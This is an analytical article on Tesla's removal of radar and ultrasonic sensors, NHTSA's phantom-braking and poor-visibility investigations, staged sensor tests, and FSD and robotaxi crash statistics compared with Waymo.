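Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, so comparing its cars before and after gives some evidence of how much the sensors helped. Tesla was also rewriting its software, which makes the effect of removing the sensors hard to separate from the effect of the new code.

### Karpathy's comparison of radar and vision

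In his June 2021 conference talk, Karpathy showed cases where the new camera-only system did better than the older one, which fused cameras with radar. *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk, describes three of them.

When a car ahead braked very hard, the radar lost track of it and then found it again, so the fused system received an interrupted record of the car's speed. On the approach to a bridge, the radar reported a stationary obstacle and the fused system slowed down unnecessarily. According to the notes, this was a very common problem with the old software. Manhole covers caused similar trouble because they can return a stronger echo than the car in front.

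The third case was a stopped truck. The fused system detected it 110 metres away, while the camera-only system started to slow at 180 metres. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), stopping within 110 metres takes a steady deceleration of 4.1 metres per second squared, which is firm braking, compared with 2.5 for stopping within 180 metres.

Karpathy chose these clips, and he was defending a decision Tesla had already made. The clips show that radar could mislead the old system, but not how often it had helped. The extra 70 metres may have come entirely from the new vision network, as may the higher precision and recall that Tesla claimed.

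According to TechTalks, Karpathy said vision had become a hundred times better than the radar, but the article doesn't include the measure he used. The viewer's notes include a crash rate of one per 5 million miles for the old system but no crash rate for the new one, which had covered 1.7 million miles on Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance. If the new system were only as safe as the old one, it would still have had a 71 percent chance of covering that distance without a crash.

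### Features that Tesla limited or withdrew

Cars built without radar initially had a longer minimum following distance and a lower top speed for Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot. Cars built without ultrasonic sensors lacked most parking functions. The dates below are approximate because Tesla releases software in stages.

| Function | What Tesla changed | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
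| Autosteer at high speed | capped at 75 mph in May 2021 | raised to 85 mph by mid-2022, still below the 90 mph allowed with radar |
| Parking distance display | missing from October 2022 | March 2023, after 5 months |
| Automatic parking | missing from October 2022 | spring 2024, after about 18 months |
| Smart Summon | missing from October 2022 | September 2024, after 23 months |

In late 2022, Templeton complained that Autopilot's speeds had not fully recovered more than a year after Tesla removed the radar. Tesla had promised, in his words, that the parking functions would return "in the near future".

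The parking functions were hard to replace partly because of where the cameras were. In 2022 the Model Y had no camera in its front bumper, and the bonnet hid the ground just ahead from the cameras behind the windscreen. The software had to store the position of a low kerb seen from several metres back and track how far the car had moved since. An ultrasonic sensor measures the remaining distance directly. The current Model Y has a bumper camera, which removes much of the difficulty.

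Safety testers also withdrew some ratings in May 2021. NHTSA removed its marks for features such as automatic emergency braking from the new Model 3 and Model Y. Consumer Reports took the Model 3 off its list of top picks, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a testing body funded by insurers, suspended its highest award. Yoney reported in June that emergency braking and collision warnings weren't working in the new cars. Musk had denied this, saying the features were active and that NHTSA removes its marks after any hardware change until it has retested the car.

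IIHS and Consumer Reports restored their ratings about a month later, after IIHS had tested the camera-only system. The cars had lost the ratings because the system was untested, not because it had failed a test. The retest is decent evidence that cameras could handle standard emergency braking in good conditions, but it provides no evidence about fog or glare.

Early camera-only versions of FSD had more trouble with unusual obstacles. IEEE Spectrum described owners' videos of version 9, released in July 2021, in which cars lurched out into highways or failed to detect concrete pillars in the middle of the road. Without the same drives repeated with radar, the videos can't show whether radar would have helped, and the old radar was poor at detecting stationary objects like the pillars.

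### Braking for nothing

Owners call it phantom braking when a car slows sharply with no obstacle ahead. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints in nine months, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter that it had 758 reports by 4 May.

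The investigation lasted more than four years and closed on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports 1,182 complaints to the agency. When complaints to Tesla are included and duplicates removed, 25,900 of 695,000 cars were the subject of complaints, or about one in 27. NHTSA identified no crashes.

Most complaints described a loss of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed, over one to three seconds. That works out to a deceleration of between 1.5 metres per second squared, which is mild, and about 9, which is as hard as most cars can brake. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

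Tesla drivers filed 107 complaints in three months, up from 34 in the 22 months before, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. This 23-fold rise in the monthly rate came after Tesla had stopped fitting radar, but the timing alone doesn't show that the loss of radar caused it.

But other explanations fit the dates at least as well. Tesla began delivering cars without radar in May 2021, but NHTSA traces the rise in complaints to November. In late October, Tesla had recalled a version of its FSD software that caused false emergency braking. NHTSA found that complaints also coincided with the recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, any of which could have prompted owners to report a problem they had had for months. Phantom braking also predates the camera-only cars. Not Tesla App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking'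 complaints* says it had been around for several years, especially at underpasses and in shadows, though it also says the problem got worse after May 2021.

The best evidence against the cameras is one sentence in NHTSA's closing document, which says Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" to vision only. This deserves more weight than the complaint counts because NHTSA saw data that outsiders haven't, but it describes only a match in timing. Tesla had cars with and without radar in 2021 and could have tested the cause by comparing them on the same roads, but it has not published such a comparison.

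Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, although Tesla did not bring radar back. Tesla had released software aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Better software can therefore probably fix most phantom braking in a camera-only car, although some owners may have stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

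### What glare, darkness and fog do to an image

A camera picks out an object by its difference in brightness or colour from the background. Bad conditions reduce that difference or hide it in noise.

Light from a low sun scatters on the windscreen and inside the lens, which adds stray light to the image. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 100 and the road behind it 150, so the difference is a third of the road's brightness. If stray light adds 1,000 to both, they become 1,100 and 1,150, and the difference falls to about 4 percent. If the pixels can't register anything above 1,000, both come out white and the car can't be distinguished from the road in that part of the image.

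In darkness, images are noisy because the number of photons each pixel collects varies randomly. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one image to the next. Suppose each pixel on a pedestrian collects 100 photons on average and each pixel on the road behind collects 110. The gap of 10 is no bigger than the noise, so a single pixel can't reliably distinguish the pedestrian from the road. If the pedestrian covers 100 pixels, averaging them makes the gap about seven times the noise, which is easy to detect. At twice the distance, the headlights deliver a quarter of the light and the pedestrian covers a quarter as many pixels, so the gap is less than twice the noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves.

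Fog and dust remove light coming from an object and scatter other light into the camera. Contrast falls exponentially with distance R. If V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, the fraction left is roughly

e^(−3R/V)

When visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22 percent of its contrast. Raindrops and dirt on the lens have a more local effect, bending or blocking light from part of the scene. The wipers can clear the glass in front of the windscreen cameras, but the side and rear cameras have no wipers.

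### How a car should detect that its cameras are failing

A camera-only car has to assess the quality of its own images. It can look for saturated areas, blur that stays in the same part of the image while the car moves, or lane lines that fade out too soon. A patch of smooth grey is harder to interpret because it could be fog or an empty road.

The warning also has to come early. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes two seconds to react covers 60 metres before braking and another 90 while braking at 5 metres per second squared. The total of 150 metres is five seconds of travel at full speed, and a warning one second before a crash comes too late for the driver to brake at all.

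When engineers set the threshold for this warning, they have to trade misses against false alarms, as they do for braking. A sensitive detector would hand control back to the driver in every low sunset. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed after April 2023 to reduce needless slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. If they did, some of the changes meant to reduce phantom braking may have made FSD worse in fog.

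Tesla has also tried to improve the images themselves. In April 2025 it described feeding the network what it calls direct photon counts, a loose term for raw sensor readings, since an ordinary camera sensor measures accumulated charge and doesn't count individual photons. Cameras usually process these readings into a picture suited to human eyes, often with 256 levels of brightness, whereas a 12-bit raw reading has 4,096. In the glare example, the dark car differs from the road by 50 levels on the 12-bit scale. If the reading is scaled evenly to 256 levels, the difference falls to about 3, which is easy to lose. Raw data therefore helps when processing would discard a faint signal, but it can't restore a saturated pixel or light that never reached the lens.

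Tesla also fitted newer cars with 5-megapixel cameras and, in version 13.2.1 (December 2024), improved camera cleaning and the handling of blocked views. It has not published measurements of how much any of these changes helps in glare or fog.

### The federal investigation of crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car hit and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of cars equipped with FSD at 2,410,002.

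On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the case covered nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and the number of vehicles under investigation had grown to 3,203,754, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency is also examining six other recent incidents that may be related.

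The case is mainly about whether the system warns drivers when its cameras can't see well. When Tesla moved to cameras alone in 2021, it added software to detect degraded visibility. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

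Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier, on 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also said limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the agency thinks the count may be too low.

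NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contains 24 questions. In one, the agency asks why Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable in 2024, by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. In another, it asks for the maximum distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla has not given these figures in any of its public talks.

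The request also revealed that Tesla had earlier given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system and has asked for the emails, tests and reports behind it. Its contents aren't public. The title suggests someone at Tesla thought radar was useful in some situation, but it could refer to a few old cases or even be ironic.

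NHTSA also listed Tesla's public statements and asked whether they were accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD (Supervised) "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a claim that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to watch closely in poor visibility, when a late warning does the most harm.

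Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, individual crashes and "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the case nor sought a recall.

The nine crashes show that the car can lose sight of the road ahead without warning the driver in time. They can't show whether FSD is worse than a human driver in the same conditions, because NHTSA selected them for poor visibility, and people also crash in glare and fog. They also don't give a crash rate for the 3.2 million vehicles.

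### Whether radar or lidar would have helped

Radar should have helped in some of the crashes. Fog droplets are far smaller than a car radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres, so they barely weaken the signal, and sun glare doesn't affect it. Even the older units were strongest at following moving vehicles. But if the lead vehicles were stationary, the radar Tesla removed might have treated them like the bridge in Karpathy's clip. NHTSA's summaries don't record which lead vehicles were moving.

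Lidar also works well in glare and darkness, but much less well in fog. Its light crosses the fog twice, so at distance R and visibility V the fog cuts the echo to e^(−6R/V) of its strength in clear air, on top of the usual loss with the square of the distance. The table applies this to a lidar that can just detect a certain object at 200 metres on a clear day.

| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar range for that object |
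|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86% | about 135 m |
| 200 m | 47% | 70 m |
| 100 m | 22% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 5% | 31 m |

These ranges are somewhat optimistic because they ignore false echoes from the fog. In the thickest fog, a car would have to slow to about 50 km/h to stop within the distance this lidar can measure. Ordinary rain weakens the pulses much less than fog does, though spray from a lorry can look like a solid object and drops on the sensor's window can block the pulses. The case for radar in fog is stronger than the case for lidar, and radar is also cheaper. Lidar still has one advantage over a camera in fog, because any echo it receives from an object gives an accurate distance.

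### Tests with dummies, fog and a painted wall

In the best-known test, published as a video in March 2025, the American engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at about 40 mph towards a child-sized dummy in several situations, and compared the car with a Lexus carrying a Luminar lidar. The Lexus stopped every time. With Autopilot on, the Tesla stopped when the dummy was standing in the road, when it darted out and when it was in front of bright lights. The Tesla hit the dummy in artificial fog and in a heavy spray of water, and drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead.

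Rober used Autopilot, which is older and simpler software than FSD, so the results don't show what Tesla's best system would have done. Luminar supplied the other car and had an interest in the outcome. The fog was a short bank across the road. A lidar pulse loses far less light crossing a few metres of fog than travelling through fog all the way to the target, so the test was easier for lidar than natural fog would be. The test would also have needed runs with water and no dummy to show that the lidar had detected the dummy and not just the water.

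Cameras can in principle detect a painted wall from how fast its image grows as the car approaches. At 40 mph, everything painted on a wall 50 metres away, including a hill meant to look 500 metres away, grows in the image by 36 percent a second. A real hill 500 metres away would grow by less than 4 percent. Later that month another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test with FSD on. A Model Y with the older Hardware 3 computer and version 12 software didn't stop, and he had to brake. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and version 13 stopped. Each car made only a few runs, and the two differed in cameras, computer and software, so the test can't show which of these made the difference. It does show that a car using cameras can stop for a painted wall.

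The Dawn Project, a campaign group that opposes FSD, ran a test in Austin in June 2025. A Model Y with version 13 of FSD repeatedly drove past a stopped school bus with flashing lights and hit a child-sized dummy crossing the road. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that sells software to carmakers, and his staff designed the test. Even if the test was fair, it is weak evidence about sensors, because a camera can easily record a large yellow bus in daylight and the fault was in how the car responded to it.

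Radar doesn't guarantee good results at night either. In 2019 the American motoring organisation AAA tested the automatic emergency braking of four cars, including a Model 3 that still had radar, and found their pedestrian detection ineffective after dark. The test covered only basic emergency braking with old radar, so we can't use it to judge FSD or the high-resolution radar on Waymo's cars.

In July 2025, the car-review site Dongchedi ran a much larger comparison in China, putting 36 models through six motorway hazards, some of them at night, such as a crashed car and unlit roadworks. A Model 3 and a Model X, running the driver-assistance software Tesla then sold in China, each avoided a collision in five of the six, the best result of any car. Many of the cars they beat had lidar. The cars attempted each hazard too few times for the exact ranking to mean much, and none of the tests involved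 thick fog or direct glare. But lidar clearly didn't make up for weaker software, at least where the cameras had enough light.

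## The crash record of supervised FSD and the robotaxis

Staged tests involve only a few cars and obstacles, while crash records cover millions of miles of ordinary traffic. Tesla has three such records: one for customers' cars running FSD (Supervised), one for robotaxis with a safety monitor on board, and one for robotaxis without a monitor. The records differ in their driving conditions and in some of their rules for what counts as a crash.

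### Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised)

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by Brad Munchen, disputes Tesla's advertised claim that FSD (Supervised) has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In an older series of quarterly reports on its Autopilot technology, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with the technology on for the third quarter of 2025. For the second quarter, it reported one per 6.69 million miles with the technology on and one per 963,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, according to *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026).

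In the quarterly series, Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or similar restraint deployed. It attributes the crash to the system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash counts as manual driving if the driver took control six seconds before impact.

Airbags often don't deploy when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, so this threshold can miss some very serious crashes. It can also distort comparisons with cars whose crashes are counted differently. Suppose one in three police-recorded crashes sets off an airbag. If a company counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but every police-recorded crash for other cars, its cars would look three times safer than they were. Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids this problem because both figures use the same threshold.

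Critics also point to the mix of roads, since city streets have more junctions and more crashes per mile than highways. Motorhead reports that 42 percent of FSD miles were off the highway in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36 percent in November 2025. If city driving has three times as many crashes per mile as highway driving, and two-thirds of ordinary driving is off the highway, the road mix alone would make human drivers look about 1.3 times worse than FSD, which is far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

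Newer cars account for some of the rest. The average American car is over 12 years old, and many have no automatic emergency braking. Comparing Teslas using the system with Teslas driven manually removes much of this bias too, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. If they turn it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving.

The most serious objection is that drivers intervene. Suppose the software alone would have a major crash every 100,000 miles, and drivers prevent 98 of every 100. The recorded rate would be one major crash per 5 million miles. If the software became twice as good, but drivers paid less attention and prevented only 96 of every 100, the rate would stay the same. Tesla's figures therefore don't measure how well the cameras would do without the driver.

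### What the federal order counts

The main independent check on Tesla's reports is a federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version in force since June 2025, defines a crash as any impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It counts the system as engaged if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, while Tesla's own method uses five seconds.

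A company must report a crash involving driver assistance only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, which include robotaxis with a safety monitor, it must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing or the damage probably exceeded $1,000. Crashes with less damage must also be reported in some cases, such as when the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved. A scrape against a kerb can therefore appear in the data for robotaxis but not for customers' cars.

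Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports, about 85 percent of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Its share of the crashes may be smaller, because its cars can report a crash over the air, whereas some manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. Tesla's systems also probably cover more miles than any other carmaker's, as Lambert acknowledges. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers".

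Tesla also withholds the crash description and software version from nearly all these reports, which the order lets companies request. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a car was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot, or whether the software caused the crash or another driver did, for example by running a red light. Lambert has been matching the reports to fatal crashes covered in the local press. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more matches. The matches show that people have died in crashes where a Tesla system was engaged at impact or shortly before it, but they don't show how often the system was to blame.

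Motorhead's evidence that FSD is getting worse comes from the same data. Tesla reported 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployment between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Active FSD subscriptions grew by only 67 percent over the year to September. The shift towards city driving explains little of the gap. If city miles are three times as dangerous as other miles, the shift would raise the crash rate by only 7 percent. But subscriptions are a poor measure of miles, because subscribers may now use the system on more of their trips. The increase is concerning, but it doesn't establish the headline claim that FSD has become less safe than human drivers.

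### Robotaxi crashes per mile

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, nearly all with a safety monitor. Tesla had reported 14 crashes, according to Gioino and to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). That is about one crash per 57,000 miles.

Motorhead counts 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

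Other counts from NHTSA's files support the total. Electrek (2026) found 22 separate reports in July, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) found 36 in the September release. Motorhead's monthly figures imply 37 by the end of August, and a late report could explain the difference of one. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) noted that Electrek's count had passed 40 by November. These counts can't show whether Tesla reported every crash, although the order provides for fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

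Motorhead puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million through September, which matches the figure Tesla gave with its third-quarter results. Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is about one every 83,000 miles.

With so few crashes, chance has a large effect. If crashes happen independently and the expected number is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k crashes:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

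The chance of 24 or more crashes would be 2.5 percent if λ were 15.4, and the chance of 24 or fewer would be 2.5 percent if λ were 35.7. Dividing 2 million miles by these two limits gives a 95 percent range of one crash per 56,000 to 130,000 miles. The same method gives the ranges below for the earlier figures.

| Robotaxi record | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
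| Mostly with a monitor, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The driverless cars crashed slightly less often, but if the true rates were the same, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in three. The two services also covered different streets and used different versions of the software. The data don't suggest that removing the monitor made crashes more frequent, but they are too limited to rule out a modest increase.

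Motorhead also concludes that crashes rose faster than miles in August and September. The monthly average rose 2.5-fold, from 3 crashes to 7.5. But if the fleet's mileage grew by 10 percent a week, mileage would have been 2.9 times as high in the later period, and the crash rate per mile would have fallen slightly.

### Why the human benchmarks don't match

Gioino compares the 14 early crashes with two figures for human drivers. The first, from Tesla's safety report, is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, or 3.5 in 800,000 miles. Against that figure, robotaxis appear four times worse, which is the comparison in the article's headline. Against the second, one crash per 500,000 miles, they look almost nine times worse. By the same calculation, the later driverless record is 2.7 times worse than the first figure and six times worse than the second.

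The lower crash rate for humans counts only crashes that police record. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and police record about 6 million crashes, or one per 530,000 miles. Many drivers who back gently into a pole never call the police, but Tesla has to report such a crash if it damages anything. The human rate also counts each crash once, though most crashes involve two vehicles, so the average vehicle is in a police-recorded crash about every 300,000 miles. That figure is the fairer comparison for a robotaxi, whose record includes every reportable crash it is involved in.

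The 229,000-mile benchmark includes less severe collisions but still doesn't count every scraped kerb. If the benchmark would count only a third of the 24 driverless crashes, the comparable rate would be one per 250,000 miles, about the same as the human rate. If it would count two-thirds, robotaxis would still crash nearly twice as often as human drivers. Nobody has published a breakdown of the crashes that would show which estimate is closer.

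Robotaxis also drive mostly on city streets, where people crash more often than the national average, so both benchmarks are too strict. But for the first 14 crashes, the comparison is also biased in Tesla's favour, because a monitor could stop the car before it hit something.

### What happened in the crashes

Tesla at first withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes too, then released all 17 filed by May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them. All 17 cars had a safety monitor. The table sorts the crashes by what happened.

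| Event | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped or creeping robotaxi | 7 | 0 to 2 mph |
| A vehicle or dog moved into the path of a moving robotaxi | 2 | 6 and 27 mph |
| The robotaxi reversed into a kerb or pole | 2 | 1 and 2 mph |
| The robotaxi hit something fixed or parked while going forwards | 4 | 4 to 18 mph |
| A remote operator drove the robotaxi into something | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |

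In nine of the 17 crashes, someone or something else ran into the robotaxi. In one of these, in July 2025, an SUV hit it from behind, and the safety monitor sought medical attention afterward. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* similarly concludes that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of the 17. Tesla wrote the crash descriptions, which seldom show whether the robotaxi had stopped abruptly or hesitated in a way that surprised the driver behind.

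The six crashes in which the software drove into something are the most relevant to sensors. In one, uneven pavement punctured a tyre and the car clipped a kerb while pulling over. In the other five, the car touched a kerb, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street and a metal chain at the entrance to a car park. These look like failures to detect an object or judge a small gap, but Tesla's descriptions don't include what the software detected. It might, for example, have detected the tow truck correctly and still steered too close.

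The chain collision is the crash most likely to have resulted from a failure to see. It was not an isolated event, since a driverless robotaxi hit another chain in Dallas in May or June 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. At 10 metres, a chain 2 centimetres thick covers about two pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Lidar pulses a tenth of a degree apart would land 1.7 centimetres apart at that distance, so some should hit the chain. A car moving at 6 mph can brake to a stop in less than a metre. Either sensor could therefore register the chain in time for the car to stop, though lidar would measure its distance directly. The software would still have to treat a faint, thin line as an obstacle.

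TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes a passenger's video of a driverless car in Austin turning into plastic posts around a kerb extension, then driving on. The video was filmed from inside the car and can't show whether the software missed the posts or misjudged the turn.

Some faults cause no crash. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The petition's evidence is three links to video footage. If the allegation is true, the cause could equally be a missed sign or a wrong decision about a sign the cameras recorded clearly.

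### Crashes with a remote operator driving

Tesla's staff can take over a robotaxi from a distance and drive it. Five of the 43 crashes happened while they were doing so.

| Date and city | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
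| August 2026, Austin | dumpster | 1 mph |

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. Because the reports cover only crashes, this doesn't show how often remote driving goes wrong. To calculate a rate, outsiders would need the number of takeovers that ended safely, which Tesla hasn't published.

The crashes are more informative about what the automated system couldn't do. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took control, according to Motorhead. SAE's standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the system, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes. Motorhead found no crash during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Remote driving doesn't disqualify Tesla's cars from Level 4, as Motorhead accepts, but the software sometimes needs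 a human driver when the car gets stuck.

Three of the five crashes are part of the driverless total. Leaving them out gives one crash per 95,000 miles for the automated system alone. That figure would be suitable for judging the software's driving but not the service, because passengers and other road users are exposed to both.

In the Dallas crash, the operator was moving the car between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV at walking pace or less. Ultrasonic sensors are good at measuring gaps of a few centimetres, so a warning from one might have prevented the contact if the part of the car that touched the SUV was within the sensor's range.

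### The Cybercab's eight crashes

By mid-November 2026, NHTSA had eight Cybercab crashes on file. Four happened in driverless passenger service in Austin, and the other four in tests with a driver on board and Tesla's driver assistance engaged, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026), which quotes Electrek.

None of the passenger-service crashes involved a speed above 5 mph. Loynds describes one Cybercab hitting a pothole, another driving off a kerb after crossing a pavement, and two being hit by other vehicles. The test crashes happened at higher speeds. One Cybercab hit an SUV at 11 mph in Lehi, Utah, and another hit a car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia.

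Electrek takes the difference as a sign that speed is the main limit on Tesla's self-driving. The reporting rules may explain much of the difference. If Tesla filed the test crashes under driver assistance, as their description suggests, it had to report only those involving an airbag deployment, a hospital visit, a death or a vulnerable road user, so a test car that scraped a pole at 3 mph would not appear in the data. The order treats a prototype driverless system as automated driving even with a safety driver on board, so the correct category depends on what software the test cars were running.

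Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds reports that a 5 mph crash in Austin caused a minor injury that needed hospital treatment. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report, both crashes with reported injuries happened during the faster tests. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, notes that fault for that crash is unknown and that Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis in the city.

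Adding eight to Motorhead's 43 would count some crashes twice. Any passenger-service crash in September should already be among the 24 driverless ones, and any in October falls outside that period. The test crashes belong with driver assistance if Tesla filed them that way. Tesla hasn't published the Cybercab's mileage, so its crash rate can't be calculated.

### Comparison with Waymo

Waymo has published results for 127 million miles without a human driver, through September 2025. It reports 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 91 percent fewer with serious injuries, according to Gioino. Waymo estimates the human crash rate in the cities where it operates, mainly from police records, and adjusts it for the streets its cars use. This comparison is better than the ones above because injuries are less likely than scrapes to go unrecorded and the human drivers face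 similar streets. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on those adjustments.

Researchers at Hunter College in New York got a much less favourable result, finding that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and more than three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford. The two results are hard to reconcile. If Waymo's rate is 9 percent of the human benchmark in its own cities, and also 1.5 times the New York drivers' rate, those drivers' rate would have to be only 6 percent of the benchmark. Slow traffic and professional drivers might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The two analyses more likely differ in which crashes they count as serious.

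Tesla has too few driverless miles for a similar study. Motorhead lists one injury crash among the 24, which gives a 95 percent range for the injury crash rate of one per 360,000 miles to one per 79 million. Serious injuries are rarer still. If human drivers had one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, an equally safe robotaxi would have a 67 percent chance of driving 2 million miles without one. Over Waymo's 127 million miles, human drivers would have about 25 such crashes.

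Waymo and Zoox have filed about 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and Waymo has driven over 200 million driverless miles. That is roughly one report per 74,000 miles, close to Tesla's one per 83,000. The comparison is crude because the 2,700 reports include Zoox's crashes, crashes during tests with drivers, and reports filed under older rules. Still, it suggests that a company can report many minor crashes and have a good injury record, so Tesla's total is weak evidence that its robotaxis are dangerous.

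Even with enough miles, a difference in crash rates between Tesla and Waymo wouldn't measure the value of lidar. Waymo's cars also carry radar, and the companies use different software. Waymo's detailed maps can record a kerb or pole before the car arrives, and such maps might have prevented some of Tesla's low-speed contacts without any extra sensor on the car. Tesla's remote staff have also driven cars into objects, a kind of crash that doesn't appear in Waymo's reports.

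Waymo's and Tesla's cars also drive in different conditions. Much of Waymo's mileage comes from San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, while Tesla's driverless miles come mainly from Texas. Waymo has also begun to use freeways, where higher speeds make crashes more severe and require a car to see farther ahead. For a time, Tesla stopped its Austin service at 11 p.m., according to Loynds, though it now runs all night. The record through September may contain relatively few miles in late-night darkness, where lidar should help most.

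Limiting the comparison to Austin, where Waymo had driven 6.34 million miles by September 2025, would remove the differences between cities. Matching the streets, hours and speeds would remove more differences, but the maps, software and remote help would still vary along with the sensors.
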